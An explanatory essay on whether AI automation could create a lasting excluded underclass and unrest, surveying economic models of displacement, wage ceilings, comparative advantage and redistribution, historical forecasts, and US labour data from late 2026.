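# Whether automation will create an excluded underclass and unrest, and what could be done about it

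## The claim that automation will create an underclass that revolts

Automation is the use of machines or software, including artificial intelligence (AI), to do tasks that people used to do for pay. Economists have debated since the early nineteenth century whether workers gain or lose from it in the long run, and most have concluded that they gain, though sometimes after painful delays. A more pessimistic view is that automation will create an underclass of people who cannot get steady work at adequate pay for long periods, and that neither they nor their children will have much chance of getting such work later. The most pessimistic version is that this underclass will eventually revolt.

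Set out step by step, the argument for a revolt has four premises:

1. Machines take over one skill after another, until only a few scarce skills earn a good living.
2. Most people cannot acquire those skills.
3. The exclusion of everyone else lasts, for the rest of their working lives and perhaps for their children's.
4. Lasting exclusion leads the excluded to political violence.

Premises 1 to 3 are economic claims about technology, training and the demand for labour. Premise 4 is political, so evidence about wages or robots cannot establish it.

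Each premise can fail while the others hold. Machines might master most skills and still raise demand for the work people still do, so that many ordinary skills keep paying. The skills that stay scarce might be teachable. Exclusion might last a decade and then give way to a recovery. Or a lasting underclass might form, but its members might stay at home, emigrate or vote for a new party rather than revolt.

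Automation could still cause unrest even if the economic premises are wrong. English farm labourers smashed threshing machines in 1830, when most farm work still needed human hands. People can riot over losing a winter's wages, or over a loss they only expect, well before anything like a permanent underclass exists.

### From the lumpenproletariat to the "useless class"

The first famous account of a class below the working class appeared in *The Communist Manifesto* of 1848, which Kyle Chayka cites in a New Yorker article about the current fear. Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels described this class, the lumpenproletariat, as a "passively rotting mass" at the bottom of the old society. They put their hopes for revolution in industrial workers, who had jobs and could bring a factory to a halt. They thought the lumpenproletariat's way of life would more likely lead it to sell its services to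 the reactionary side, so they doubted something close to premise 4.

The Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal brought the word "underclass" into American debate with his book *Challenge to Affluence* (1963). He used it for unemployed, unemployable and underemployed people whom economic change was cutting off from the rest of the nation. In the 1980s American journalists used it for the inner-city poor, often with crime and welfare in mind more than jobs. The automation argument depends on Myrdal's meaning, which covers people excluded by economic change, however they behave.

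Myrdal also signed the best-known automation warning of the period. On 22 March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum on three upheavals it saw under way, in weaponry, human rights and "cybernation", its word for automation by self-regulating, computer-controlled machines. Dissent's *The Triple Revolution* names the drafters as W. H. Ferry of the Fund for the Republic, the science writer Gerard Piel and the economist Robert Theobald, and lists the civil rights leader Bayard Rustin and the socialist writer Michael Harrington among the signers.

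Most of the memorandum dealt with cybernation. The committee expected almost unlimited productive capacity, a shrinking need for manual labour, rising skill requirements for the remaining jobs and, as a result, mounting unemployment. This is an early form of premises 1 and 2. *Cybernation and Human Rights* (Theobald, 1964) described systems that a few people at computers could control and that could almost repair themselves. Theobald insisted that this was not just a continuation of the previous 150 years of industrial change.

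The committee worried about how people would get an income. Monthly Review's *Beyond Automation* (1964), a reply from further left, stated the problem more sharply than the memorandum had. It argued that people's income, and so their spending, depends on employment, while rising productivity depends on eliminating employment, and concluded that capitalism could not resolve this conflict. The committee thought legislation could, and asked for public works, cheap housing and, most radically, a commitment to give every individual "an adequate income as a matter of right". Modern Age's *To get the whole world out of bed* criticized that phrase in particular.

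Half a century later, the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari revived the fear under a harsher name. In *Homo Deus* (2016), he suggested that AI might produce a "useless class" of people unemployable, not just unemployed. He later added that it is harder to struggle against irrelevance than against exploitation. If he is right, premise 4 is harder to defend, at least as a prediction of successful revolt, because people whose work nobody needs cannot strike.

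### The "permanent underclass" of 2025 and 2026

The phrase "permanent underclass" began as a joke among people in the technology industry, though Chayka found a sincere fear behind it. The fullest reporting is the journalist Jasmine Sun's New York Times essay *Is Silicon Valley building a permanent underclass?* (2026), which draws on more than fifty interviews, by her count in *Notes on AI, Labor, and China* (2026). She describes a theory that people have little time left to build wealth, because once AI and robots can replace human labour entirely, everyone will stay in the class they are in at that point. The owners of capital will have machines to work for them, and everyone else will live on welfare. A 23-year-old founder told her that this year is a human's "last chance to be a part of the innovation".

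Myrdal was writing about people who had already lost their place in the economy, whereas many of the people Sun quotes earn very good salaries and worry about keeping their rank. The blogger Scott Alexander mocks this worry in Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*. He says that poor people are not the ones spreading the meme, and that it plays on the fears of neurotic, well-off people who don't want to miss out on becoming oligarchs. Even if he is right, this doesn't affect whether the theory is true. He also argues, more forcefully, that there is only a "tiny shoreline" of outcomes between human extinction and abundance for all in which a few owners capture everything. This weakens the version of the theory in which machines do all work. It weakens the four-premise argument much less, because that argument requires only that machines do enough work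 to leave just a few scarce skills worth paying for.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has come closest to stating that narrower argument. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) warned of an "unemployed or very-low-wage 'underclass'" that would at first be made up of people with lower intellectual ability, then take in more of the population as AI improved. In 2025 he had told the news site Axios that democracy relies on the average person having leverage through the economic value they create. His tone had softened by May 2026, when he cited the Jevons paradox at a press briefing alongside the head of JPMorgan Chase (Fortune, 2026). The paradox is the observation that using a resource more efficiently can increase the total demand for it. If it applies to labour, premise 1 is doubtful.

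Most economists and AI experts do not expect a permanent underclass, according to Sun. She contrasts Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia, who suggests that no job is safe in the long run once AI outperforms people at everything, with David Autor of MIT, who expects new industries to arise as consumers find new things to want. The labour economist Kathryn Anne Edwards does not foresee a new permanent idle class either, though Platformer's *How to help knowledge workers who lose their jobs to AI* adds that she considers it deeply uncertain whether more jobs will be lost or created. Much of this disagreement is over premise 3, where "permanent" may be too strong a condition. The Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey reminded Sun that the short run of economic theory "can be a lifetime". A recovery that takes twenty years would be little comfort to someone who loses their job at fifty and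 never works again.

Tao Lin, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, predicted in November 2026 that "broadly superhuman AI" would arrive by about the end of 2027, meaning systems at least as good as the best human expert in almost every field. He was speaking in an interview with Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit, and Free Press Journal's *'All Humans Will Be Permanently Unemployable'* (2026) notes that the forecast was his own and not the company's position. He expected nearly everyone to lose their current job, move to another occupation for a while, and then become unemployable and dependent on the state, with "no hope of ever finding employment again".

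Accounts of Lin's timeline conflict. Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says Pretty Much All Humans Will Become "Permanently Unemployable"*, wrote in Futurism that Lin expected all this within months. That seems to be a misreading that confuses when AI becomes capable with when people lose their work. Lin said companies would first have to design better robots and manufacture billions of them, and IT之家's *Anthropic研究员预测2027年底AI在几乎所有领域超越顶尖专家* (2026) reports that he thought mass unemployment in 2027 very unlikely.

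Wilkins also points out that Anthropic was days away from selling shares to the public, that its employees receive equity, and that frightening talk about a product can make it look powerful to investors. That financial interest is real, but in the same interview Lin urged AI companies to slow their research to a quarter of its current pace, which someone trying to raise the share price would be unlikely to do.

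Lin's scenario also differs from the four-premise argument. He expects no skills to be scarce by the end of the process, so premise 2 would no longer apply. The class he describes would include nearly everybody, so it would hardly be an underclass. Only the owners of the machines would be above it, and in a democracy it would hold almost all the votes. Lin also expects the state to support it.

### The failed forecast of 1964

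One reply to Lin is that similar predictions have been wrong before. The pseudonymous blogger Polemic Paine (2026), in *AI and the Fear of Mass Unemployment*, recalls that about nine in ten working Americans farmed in 1790 and that under 2 per cent do now. A farmer told of this decline in advance would have wrongly predicted mass idleness. The Triple Revolution memorandum made the same mistake in 1964. Toby Walsh (2023), in *More than programming?*, notes that the American economy had since added over 70 million jobs.

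Walsh, an AI researcher, finds this less reassuring than it looks, because no law of economics, he argues, requires a new technology to create as many jobs as it destroys. He points to the history of the horse, a comparison the economist Wassily Leontief drew in 1952. Railways and the telegraph took over carrying people and messages over long distances, yet the number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, because a growing economy found other work for them. After the internal combustion engine arrived, the number fell to about three million by 1960. The trend up to 1900 was therefore a very poor guide to the next sixty years.

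Polemic Paine answers that horses owned nothing and could not trade. People whom the owners of AI will not employ could still cut one another's hair, teach one another's children and grow vegetables, unless the owners also held the land, water and energy. This is a good answer to the claim that all work would vanish, but a weaker one to the claim about an underclass, because people who can sell only to others as poor as themselves may work all day and still not earn an adequate living.

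So the record since 1964 is some evidence, but it covers machines that took over some tasks and left people free to move to others. The memorandum's failed prediction does not settle whether AI will take over the new tasks as well. The memorandum was also partly right. Walsh observes that computers have radically changed which jobs exist, what skills they need and what they pay. He also cites a 2015 figure that 22 per cent of American men aged 21 to 30 without a college degree had not worked in the previous twelve months. The figure alone does not show that machines were the cause.

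### Tasks, jobs and the people the statistics miss

A task is a piece of work within a job, and automation usually takes over tasks before it takes over whole jobs. Walsh gives the example of lawyers. By one estimate, machines could soon do the tasks that fill about a quarter of a lawyer's time. No lawyer's whole job would disappear, but if the amount of legal work stayed the same, three quarters of the lawyers could do it. If cheaper advice brought in enough new clients, all of them might keep their jobs. Walsh calls work "closed" if there is a fixed amount of it, such as processing insurance claims, and "open" if it expands as it gets cheaper, such as chemistry research. Most jobs fall somewhere in between. Displacement, the loss of work or pay by people whose tasks a machine has taken over, therefore depends on demand as well as on what the machine can do.

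The unemployment rate is a poor guide to how many people have lost their place in the economy. It counts only people who are looking for a job, as a share of those who are working or looking. The participation rate is the share of all adults who are doing either. In a town of 100 adults where 60 have jobs, 5 are looking and 35 are doing neither, participation is 65 per cent and unemployment is 5 out of 65, or 7.7 per cent. If three of the five stop looking, participation falls to 62 per cent and unemployment falls to 3.2 per cent, although nobody has found work. An underclass could therefore grow while the unemployment rate fell.

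The labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than owners of capital, can also mislead. If national income rises from 100 to 150 and total pay from 60 to 75, the labour share falls from 60 to 50 per cent even though workers as a group earn a quarter more. A falling labour share means that owners are gaining faster than workers. We can't tell from it whether workers are getting poorer or how evenly pay is divided among them.

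Unrest is collective disorder driven by a political or economic grievance, such as riots, machine-breaking and violent protest. Political violence is violence against people or property for a political end, and one person can commit it alone. One man's attempt to firebomb the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in April 2026 would be political violence without unrest if his motive was political. Premise 4 is about what a class will do, and a lone attacker is weak evidence of that.

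### Poor, unemployed or excluded

People who argue about the underclass often confuse three groups that only partly overlap. The poor lack income, though many of them may work full time. The unemployed lack jobs and are looking for them, but they may never be poor if they have decent benefits and find work within a few months. The excluded, who are the underclass proper, have little prospect of returning to steady, adequate work. Many of them will have stopped looking, so they may not appear in the unemployment figures. They need not be poor either. If Lin's prediction came true and governments paid people generously, nearly everyone would be excluded but perhaps no one would be poor.

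The difference between poverty and exclusion matters for policy. In *On AI*, Gene Sperling (2026), a former economic adviser to Presidents Clinton and Obama, complains that Silicon Valley has promoted basic income, a regular cash payment to every adult, as a way to cope with permanently higher joblessness rather than counteract it. He wants full employment to be the goal. Cash payments can deal with poverty, but he objects that they don't reduce exclusion.

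Motives also differ. A researcher who had worked at two leading AI companies told Sun that some colleagues worry about jobs and inequality because they care about people, while others fear insurrection because it would be bad for business. Alex Karp, chief executive of the software company Palantir, gave the business reason publicly in March 2026, when he called political unrest the biggest challenge to AI in the United States and warned that nobody in his position would make money if the country blew up.

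Policy towards an underclass therefore has two aims, preventing poverty and preventing unrest, and a measure can achieve one without the other. A monthly payment might lift every displaced worker above the poverty line but still leave many of them angry at having no place in the economy. A government might prevent unrest with police, or by paying the groups most likely to riot, while leaving poorer and less organised people without help.

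## How automation could shut people out of well-paid work for good

Economists who study how machines affect pay usually start from tasks rather than whole jobs. In Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's model, every product requires a set of tasks, and firms give each task to a person or a machine, whichever does it more cheaply. Selling a shirt, for instance, requires designing it, spinning the yarn, weaving and dyeing the cloth, keeping the accounts and finding buyers. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) uses the model to explain why one technology can raise pay while another lowers it.

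Automation takes tasks away from workers, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the displacement effect. It also has a productivity effect: production becomes cheaper, so firms sell more and need more people for the tasks that machines still can't do. New technology may also create new tasks that people do better than machines, such as database design or computer security. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the reinstatement effect because it brings labour back into production.

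An industry's wage bill equals the value it adds multiplied by the labour share. If automation cuts the labour share from 60 to 50 per cent in an industry that adds $100 million of value a year, value added has to rise above $120 million before the wage bill exceeds its original $60 million.

Automation that saves employers only a little money can harm workers more than automation that saves a lot, because it still displaces people but creates hardly any demand for labour elsewhere. Acemoglu and Restrepo call these "so-so technologies", and their example is automated customer service.

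The balance between the work that automation displaces and the work that new tasks create has changed over time. When American farms mechanised, the labour share in agriculture fell from 33 to 17 per cent between about 1850 and 1870, but factories were creating so many new tasks that the labour share in industry rose from 47 per cent in 1850 to 55 per cent by 1890. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that between 1947 and 1987 displacement cut the demand for labour by 0.48 per cent a year, while new tasks raised it by 0.47 per cent. Between 1987 and 2017, they estimate, displacement cut demand by 0.7 per cent a year and new tasks raised it by only 0.35 per cent.

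Growth in the American wage bill per head fell over the same two periods from 2.5 to 1.33 per cent a year. Most of this slowdown came from a drop in productivity growth from 2.4 to 1.54 per cent, and a smaller part came from the shift in tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo also measure displacement indirectly, inferring it from falls in an industry's labour share that the prices of labour and capital do not explain, so they would count a fall caused by, say, weaker unions as automation.

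In *Tasks at work*, Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025) divided American workers into 500 groups by education, gender, age, race and birthplace, and compared them from 1980 to 2016 to see who bears the losses from automation. Where automation took 10 per cent of a group's tasks, the group's wages fell by 12 per cent and its hours per person by 8.2 per cent, relative to other groups. A group can fall 12 per cent behind and still earn more than it used to if pay in general has risen enough.

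In the simplest version of Acemoglu and colleagues' model, automation always raises the average wage if markets are competitive and firms can get as much capital as they want at a constant cost. But the average can rise while the displaced group's pay falls. They also assume that every group of workers keeps some tasks that neither machines nor other workers can do. They need this assumption to guarantee that their equations have a solution, but it means that no group in the model can become redundant, so the model can't be used to judge whether one might.

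### The wage ceiling

Once a machine can do a task, no employer will pay a person more per unit of work than the machine costs per unit. If software writes a report for $2, a person who writes three reports an hour can earn at most $6 an hour by writing them. If the software's cost falls to $1 a report, that maximum falls to $3 an hour.

The cost of automating a job has no effect on wages while it is higher than workers' current pay. Suppose report writers earn $25 an hour and finish three reports an hour, which is about $8.33 a report. Software that does the same work costs $64 a report, but its cost halves every year. The writers' pay will be unaffected for almost three years. Two years after that, the software will limit their pay to $6 an hour. A job can therefore look safe for a long time and then quickly lose most of its pay, without any change in the pace of technical progress.

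The ceiling limits pay only for the task, so displaced workers can escape it by changing jobs. A report writer who earned $25 an hour and can drive a bus for $22 loses $3 an hour, instead of the $19 they would lose by continuing to write reports at the ceiling. An exit option is another job or place that a displaced worker can realistically move to, and how much people lose depends mostly on how good their exit options are. If thousands of report writers become bus drivers, they will push down drivers' pay too, which hurts people whose own tasks no machine can do. If the minimum wage is above the ceiling, employers will stop hiring people for the task, so workers will lose the job itself rather than part of their pay.

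The calculation also assumes that customers think the machine's work is as good as the person's. If they would pay $5 more for a report written by a person, the ceiling in the example would rise from $6 to $21.

### Why the last skills can become more valuable

Pay for tasks that machines can't yet do may rise sharply. In a simplified example, a kitchen cabinet takes an hour of cutting and an hour of fitting, and the wood is free. A town has 100 cutters and 100 fitters, who make 100 cabinets an hour. The cabinets sell for $60 each, and every worker earns $30 an hour.

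Then firms get a machine that cuts a cabinet's parts for $2. A cutter can now earn at most $2 an hour by cutting. The town has only 100 fitters, so it still makes 100 cabinets an hour, and customers still pay $60. Firms compete for the fitters, whose pay rises towards $58. Fitting has become a bottleneck, a task that limits how much everyone else can produce.

Fitters' high pay attracts the cutters, and how much everyone then earns depends on demand. If all 100 cutters retrain as fitters and the town can sell 200 cabinets an hour at $40 each, everyone earns $38 an hour, which is more than before the machine. If people don't want that many cabinets and the price drops to $20, everyone earns $18. Finally, a new robot can fit a cabinet for $5. Fitters can now earn at most $5 an hour, and the price of a cabinet falls to $7.

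Todd (2025) recounts in *The skills AI will make more valuable (and how to learn them)* that cash machines cut the number of tellers per American bank branch from 21 to 13. This made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened many more of them, and total teller employment rose for two decades. It fell only when online banking took over much more of the job.

Rising pay for skills that have not yet been automated is poor evidence that they will stay valuable. In a simulation by the research group Epoch AI that Todd describes, wages rise about tenfold and then plunge in the late 2030s, when machines take over the last tasks that needed people. If people remain necessary for just 1 per cent of tasks, wages in the same model keep rising indefinitely. But in that version everybody moves into those tasks. If most people could not learn them, as premise 2 of the argument for a revolt holds, the few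 who could would collect the gains.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, found a similar path for wages in a model of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the work people do. In their model, automation pulls wages down, while capital accumulation pulls them up by making the remaining human tasks more productive. If there is a limit to how complex human work can be, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse, however much people save. Wages can also fall well before that point. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) adds that they may fall even without full automation if machines take over tasks faster than capital builds up.

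### Restrepo's model of an economy with AGI

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) works out where wages would end up in the long run if AI could do everything. He assumes that every kind of work people do can be replicated with some finite amount of computing power, or "compute", with robots where the work is physical. He also assumes that compute grows without limit, that markets are competitive, and that doubling all labour and compute doubles output.

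He then divides work by whether the economy can keep growing without more of it. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy, growing food, moving goods and doing science, has to expand or growth will stall. Supplementary work, such as crafts, hospitality or customer support, can stay at a fixed amount without slowing growth. Restrepo proves that machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them. Some supplementary work may still be done only by people.

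People still earn something in this economy. If the compute needed to replicate an hour of an electrician's work could otherwise produce $40 worth of goods, an electrician saves the economy $40 an hour and earns that much. This is the same wage ceiling as before, with the machine's cost measured by what else its computing power could produce. People in supplementary jobs that are not automated earn less than their ceiling, because if they earned more, automating their jobs would be profitable.

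Pay therefore stops growing while the economy keeps growing. If national income rises from 100 to 1,000 and total pay stays at 60, labour's share of income falls from 60 to 6 per cent. In Restrepo's model, that share eventually falls to zero, and nearly all income goes to the owners of compute.

This could take a very long time. Restrepo estimates that a brain can perform 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second and that all the world's computers together can perform about 10^21. Even at the lower figure, eight billion brains would have tens of thousands of times the capacity of those computers. He gets a negligible labour share by comparing people with the 10^54 operations per second that computers might reach in the distant future.

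Restrepo also proves that total wages in the AGI economy are never lower than they were before AI. If they were lower, a group of workers could move to a zone without AI, produce what they used to produce, and add more to output than they did in the AGI economy. In an efficient economy those workers would already have moved, so total wages can't be lower.

In the cabinet-making example, full automation leaves workers better off than no automation but worse off than partial automation. An hour's pay buys half a cabinet at the start, 0.95 of one after the cutting machine arrives and the cutters retrain (with cabinets selling at $40), and 0.71 of one after the robot arrives. A cutter who never retrained and can earn only $2 an hour can then buy less than a third of a cabinet with an hour's pay.

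*Discussion* (Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian, 2025), a reply to Restrepo, makes the same objection to his starting point. Today's economy is already partly automated, so his proof doesn't show that workers would gain by going from here to full automation. The paper adds that owners of AI might gain enough political power to stop paying workers what their work adds to output.

The proof also requires that compute and labour be the only scarce inputs, but workers in the AI-free zone also need energy and somewhere to live. If the AGI economy competes with them for land and energy, they can't produce what they used to, and the argument fails. Restrepo concedes this but replies that AI would help expand the supply of both. He adds that wages and returns to land would still rise in total, though that doesn't help a worker who owns no land.

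The speed of automation matters as much as its eventual outcome. If computing power is scarce, Restrepo expects machines to take over tasks gradually, as each becomes worth the computing power it requires, so workers have time to move to other tasks. If computing power is plentiful and firms are waiting only for better algorithms, each breakthrough can eliminate employment in a task at once. Once machines can do every task that a group of workers can do, that group's wages must fall because its members have no other tasks to move to.

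Thompson and colleagues think the change could be slow. They cite an estimate that even if the cost of automation halved every year, it would still make economic sense for decades to employ people for tasks that computer vision could already do.

### Unlimited wants, comparative advantage and the human touch

A common reply to all this is that people always want more, so there will always be more work to do. The record supports this so far. Hötte, Somers and Theodorakopoulos (2022), in *Technology and jobs*, reviewed 127 studies of industrialised countries published between 1988 and 2021. They found more support for the idea that technology creates work than for the idea that it destroys jobs, though low-skilled, production and manufacturing workers lost out. The review counts studies rather than jobs, so it is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

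The economist Noah Smith argues in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that new human tasks seem to have appeared faster than machines replaced old ones. But unlimited wants guarantee only unlimited demand for goods and services. If machines can satisfy each new want more cheaply than people can, consumers will buy more without employers hiring anyone to provide it. Unlimited wants will keep people employed only if enough new wants lead to tasks that people can do more cheaply than machines. Acemoglu and Restrepo call the creation of such tasks the reinstatement effect, and they found that it slowed after 1987.

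A more sophisticated reply appeals to comparative advantage, the principle David Ricardo used in 1817 to explain why two countries gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can write 100 legal memos or 20 lesson plans, and a person can write one memo or one lesson plan. The AI is far better at both, but it gives up five memos for each lesson plan it writes, while a person gives up only one. The person therefore has a comparative advantage in lesson plans, and the economy produces more if the person writes some of them and leaves the AI more time for memos.

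According to Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage*, comparative advantage will keep people in work because people are limited by time and AI by compute. *AGI will not make labor worthless* compares AI to a professor who might also be the better assembly-line worker but can't do both jobs at once, which leaves work for people who are worse at both.

Having a comparative advantage in some work does not determine what that work pays. Suppose an AI writes 20 lesson plans an hour and a person writes one. If an hour of the AI's time costs $10, each of its plans costs 50 cents, so the person can earn at most 50 cents an hour. If compute is so scarce that the AI's hour costs $1,000, the person can earn up to $50. The person's comparative advantage is the same in both cases. Walsh has doubts about the pay as well as the number of jobs. According to *On comparative advantage and AGI*, nothing ensures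 that the jobs will pay more than some minimum. *Why I’m Worried About Job Loss* agrees that people could keep a comparative advantage in a few leftover tasks but earn a fraction of today's wages.

The professor also differs from the machine because nobody can manufacture more professors to fill the assembly line. A commenter on *AGI will not make labor worthless* imagines robots that cost a twentieth as much as people. If they work as fast as people, the most a $30-an-hour job could pay falls to $1.50 an hour. The commenter says factories might make a hundred million robots a year, compared with the 90 million or so cars they already make. Todd is more cautious about the pace. He estimates that automating all manual work would require about a billion robots, while production is still in the millions.

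People need land, food and energy to stay alive, and machines use some of the same resources. If machines can produce more value from those resources than people can, the machines' owners can outbid people for them. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, warns that pay might then not cover even basic needs. People would still have a comparative advantage in some task, meaning one at which they were relatively best, but it wouldn't pay enough to live on.

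That leaves jobs in which customers want a person. Restrepo thinks enough compute could make up for the lack of a human touch, and asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if they could have a tireless AI that knew them perfectly. Thompson and colleagues counter that people watch a race partly because they care about the athletes' struggle, and that no amount of compute would make a machine into such an athlete. Such work has no wage ceiling, because the machine does not make the same product.

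How much people would pay for this is uncertain. Todd points out that most couples would prefer live musicians at their wedding, but most use recordings because they are much cheaper. He also doubts that there would be enough of these jobs to keep pay high for everyone who wanted one.

Even so, this objection weakens Restrepo's result more than the other two do. If people kept spending a tenth of their income on services they would accept only from other people, labour would keep roughly a tenth of national income however fast compute grew. With national income at 1,000, labour would receive about 100, well above the original wage bill of 60. Whether this prevented an underclass would depend on which services people bought, because sport and music pay a few stars extremely well, while nursing, teaching and child care employ millions.

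Physical work might resist automation because movement and perception, which come easily to people, often take machines enormous amounts of computation, an observation known as Moravec's paradox. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) changes Restrepo's assumptions to allow for this. If essential physical tasks need enough computation relative to the supply, people keep doing them for a long time and labour's share of income stays above zero. In that case the safest occupations might be ones that pay modestly today, such as cleaning or plumbing, although people leaving office work would crowd into them.

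### What would make exclusion last

An underclass can form only if people cannot get back into good work, and automation could cause this in several ways.

People who lose their jobs to automation forget skills they don't practise, and employers wonder about a gap of several years on an application. Automation may also remove the junior tasks that prepare people for senior ones, which is why economists watch entry-level hiring closely. It also makes retraining risky. Suppose a two-year course costs $60,000 in fees and lost pay and leads to a job that pays $15,000 a year more. The student needs four years in the new job to break even, so the job has to stay safe from automation for six years after the course begins. If machines are improving quickly and nobody knows which jobs will be automated next, each person may be sensible not to retrain, even though this leaves them all excluded from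 well-paid work.

A lack of savings makes it even harder to leave a shrinking occupation. Someone with $60,000 in the bank can take a risk, move to another city or wait for a better offer. A worker with no savings must take the first job available, often in the same occupation, and has less to spend on preparing their children for other work.

Inheritance could extend exclusion to the next generation. At present, a person with no inheritance can build wealth from wages. Someone who earns $50,000 a year and saves a tenth of it at a 5 per cent return will have about $330,000 after thirty years. If their pay falls to $15,000 and they spend all of it on living costs, they will have nothing. A neighbour who inherits $300,000 and keeps it invested at the same return will have about $1.3 million. If most national income goes to capital, what people inherit will affect their income more than anything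 they do at work. Lower returns, large families or inheritance taxes would narrow the gap.

Workers would also lose the bargaining power they get from strikes, which hurt employers by stopping production. When the fitters in the cabinet town were the bottleneck, a walkout by 100 people halted the whole trade. Once the robot can do their work for $5 a cabinet, a walkout costs the employer almost nothing. The power of a strike depends more on where workers stand in the economy than on how many of them there are, which is why a few thousand dockers or train drivers can win concessions that millions of unemployed people can't. Restrepo, writing about the worth of people's work rather than their bargaining power, argues that the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working today, but that in the AGI economy "we would not be missed".

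Workers would not lose this bargaining power all at once. As fewer tasks are left to humans, the people who do them could gain more leverage than any union has today. But they might not use it to help anyone else. Electricians who can stop a data centre, for example, might just ask for higher pay for electricians.

Some of these mechanisms are easier to undo than others. Cash can replace missing savings, and a few years of strong demand for labour can bring many people with rusty skills back to work. The effects of inheritance and the loss of strike power could last much longer, because they do not end when one generation retires. Losing the power to strike also removes one way people without property have forced governments to act on their behalf.

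### Whether the owners would escape

The people Jasmine Sun interviewed in Silicon Valley hoped to stay out of the underclass by owning shares. In the essay *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, Borretti argues that this won't work. He assumes, in a scenario set in 2036 or earlier, that AI can do all mental and physical work better and more cheaply than people. He admits that he can't prove this will happen.

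Borretti pictures the resulting society as a pyramid. Machines form the base and do all the work, and the state is at the top because it has the monopoly on force. Between them is a thin layer of owners. Borretti argues that neither the machines nor the state needs these owners, because machines run the companies and the state can deal directly with the machines when it wants something made. The owners have only legal titles, which are worth something as long as the state enforces them.

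States have respected property partly out of self-interest. If a government seizes factories today, the people who run them and invest in them leave or stop trying, and the country gets poorer. An obedient AI would keep working for whoever held the shares. Borretti therefore expects that if owners object to the state requisitioning their planes and factories in a serious war, the state will take their assets without any loss of production. Politicians would then lose power too, because a government that waits for human decisions reacts more slowly than one that leaves them to AI. States under military pressure would hand over more and more decisions, until the people nominally in charge made none.

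Borretti's argument about property is the more convincing half, because he identifies a real reason for governments' restraint and shows how AI could remove it. But it depends on the extreme premise that people would do no essential work. If they did even a small share, seizing companies would drive away people the state needed. Borretti concedes that an economy in which people keep productive roles alongside AI might outperform one run by AI alone. He also assumes that the rich have little political power, whereas Thompson and colleagues fear that they would have far too much. The underclass could do badly either way, under a state that no longer needed its labour or under owners who controlled the state.

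### Redistribution and cheaper goods

Borretti's scenario suggests a partial answer to the fear of mass poverty. A state strong enough to confiscate the machines could also tax them, and he expects it to do so and pay welfare to everyone else. The tax rate could be low if AI makes a country much richer. In the example where national income grows from 100 to 1,000 and total pay stays at 60, owners receive 940. A 6.4 per cent tax on that income would raise about 60, enough to double what workers get. Restrepo mentions a universal income and public ownership of compute as ways of sharing the gains.

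In a rich AGI economy, the obstacle to supporting people without work would be political. Voters could still far outnumber owners, and democratic governments already pay pensions to millions of people who no longer work and cannot strike. But pensioners have working relatives and a claim based on past contributions, and their country still depends on its workers. No democracy has yet had to support most of its adults without needing their labour. Support would also be much harder to fund in the early years, when many people may have lost good jobs and national income has grown by a few per cent rather than tenfold.

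The other reply is that cheaper goods would make up for lower pay. How much a household can buy depends on its real income, which Hötte and colleagues define as income from wages and capital divided by prices. If pay and all prices halve, a household living on wages can buy as much as before. But prices fall only if firms pass on their savings, and Hötte and colleagues note that weak competition can prevent this.

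Prices won't all fall together. AI can make a legal document or a cabinet cheaper, but it can't easily make more land in the middle of a city. Suppose a household earns $3,000 a month and spends half of it on rent. If its pay halves, the price of everything except housing falls by 80 per cent, and richer buyers keep rents where they are, then rent will take all of its pay. It will have nothing left for the other things it used to buy, even though their cost has fallen from $1,500 to $300. If its rent had been $1,000, it would have $500 left for goods that used to cost $2,000 and now cost $400, so it would be slightly better off. A family that owned its home outright could buy two and a half times as much as it used to on half the pay.

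## What the labour market shows by late 2026

Unemployment in the United States was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, down from 4.5 per cent a year earlier, and the number of unemployed people had fallen from 7.8 million to 6.9 million. Carbonaro (2026), in *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027*, also reports that employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when economists had expected them to add over 90,000. Hourly wages rose 3 per cent over twelve months while prices rose 3.7 per cent, according to Rainey (2026) in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, so an average hour's pay bought about 0.7 per cent less than a year before.

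Economists disagreed about the report. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called it "awesomely strong", because nearly everyone who wants a job already has one and employers can't find more people to hire. Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union called it "shockingly weak" and described a "low hire, low fire" market. In such a market, people who have jobs tend to keep them, but people looking for their first job struggle to find one. The unemployment rate averages the two groups.

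### Whether people have given up looking

Rainey also reports that the labour force shrank by one million over the year, but this figure compares months based on different population estimates. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) updates its population estimates each January and does not revise earlier months. According to BLS's *Adjustments to Household Survey Population Estimates in January 2026* (2026), the latest update alone took 1.4 million people out of the measured labour force, largely because the new estimates include fewer men aged 25 to 54 and more women over 65. The reported drop therefore does not show that a million people stopped looking for work, which would have lowered unemployment through the kind of exclusion that the underclass argument predicts.

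In *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, the economist Guy Berger (2026) uses an experimental BLS series that also applies the update to earlier months. On that series, the labour force grew by 337,000 over the year, compared with more than a million the year before, so growth did slow sharply.

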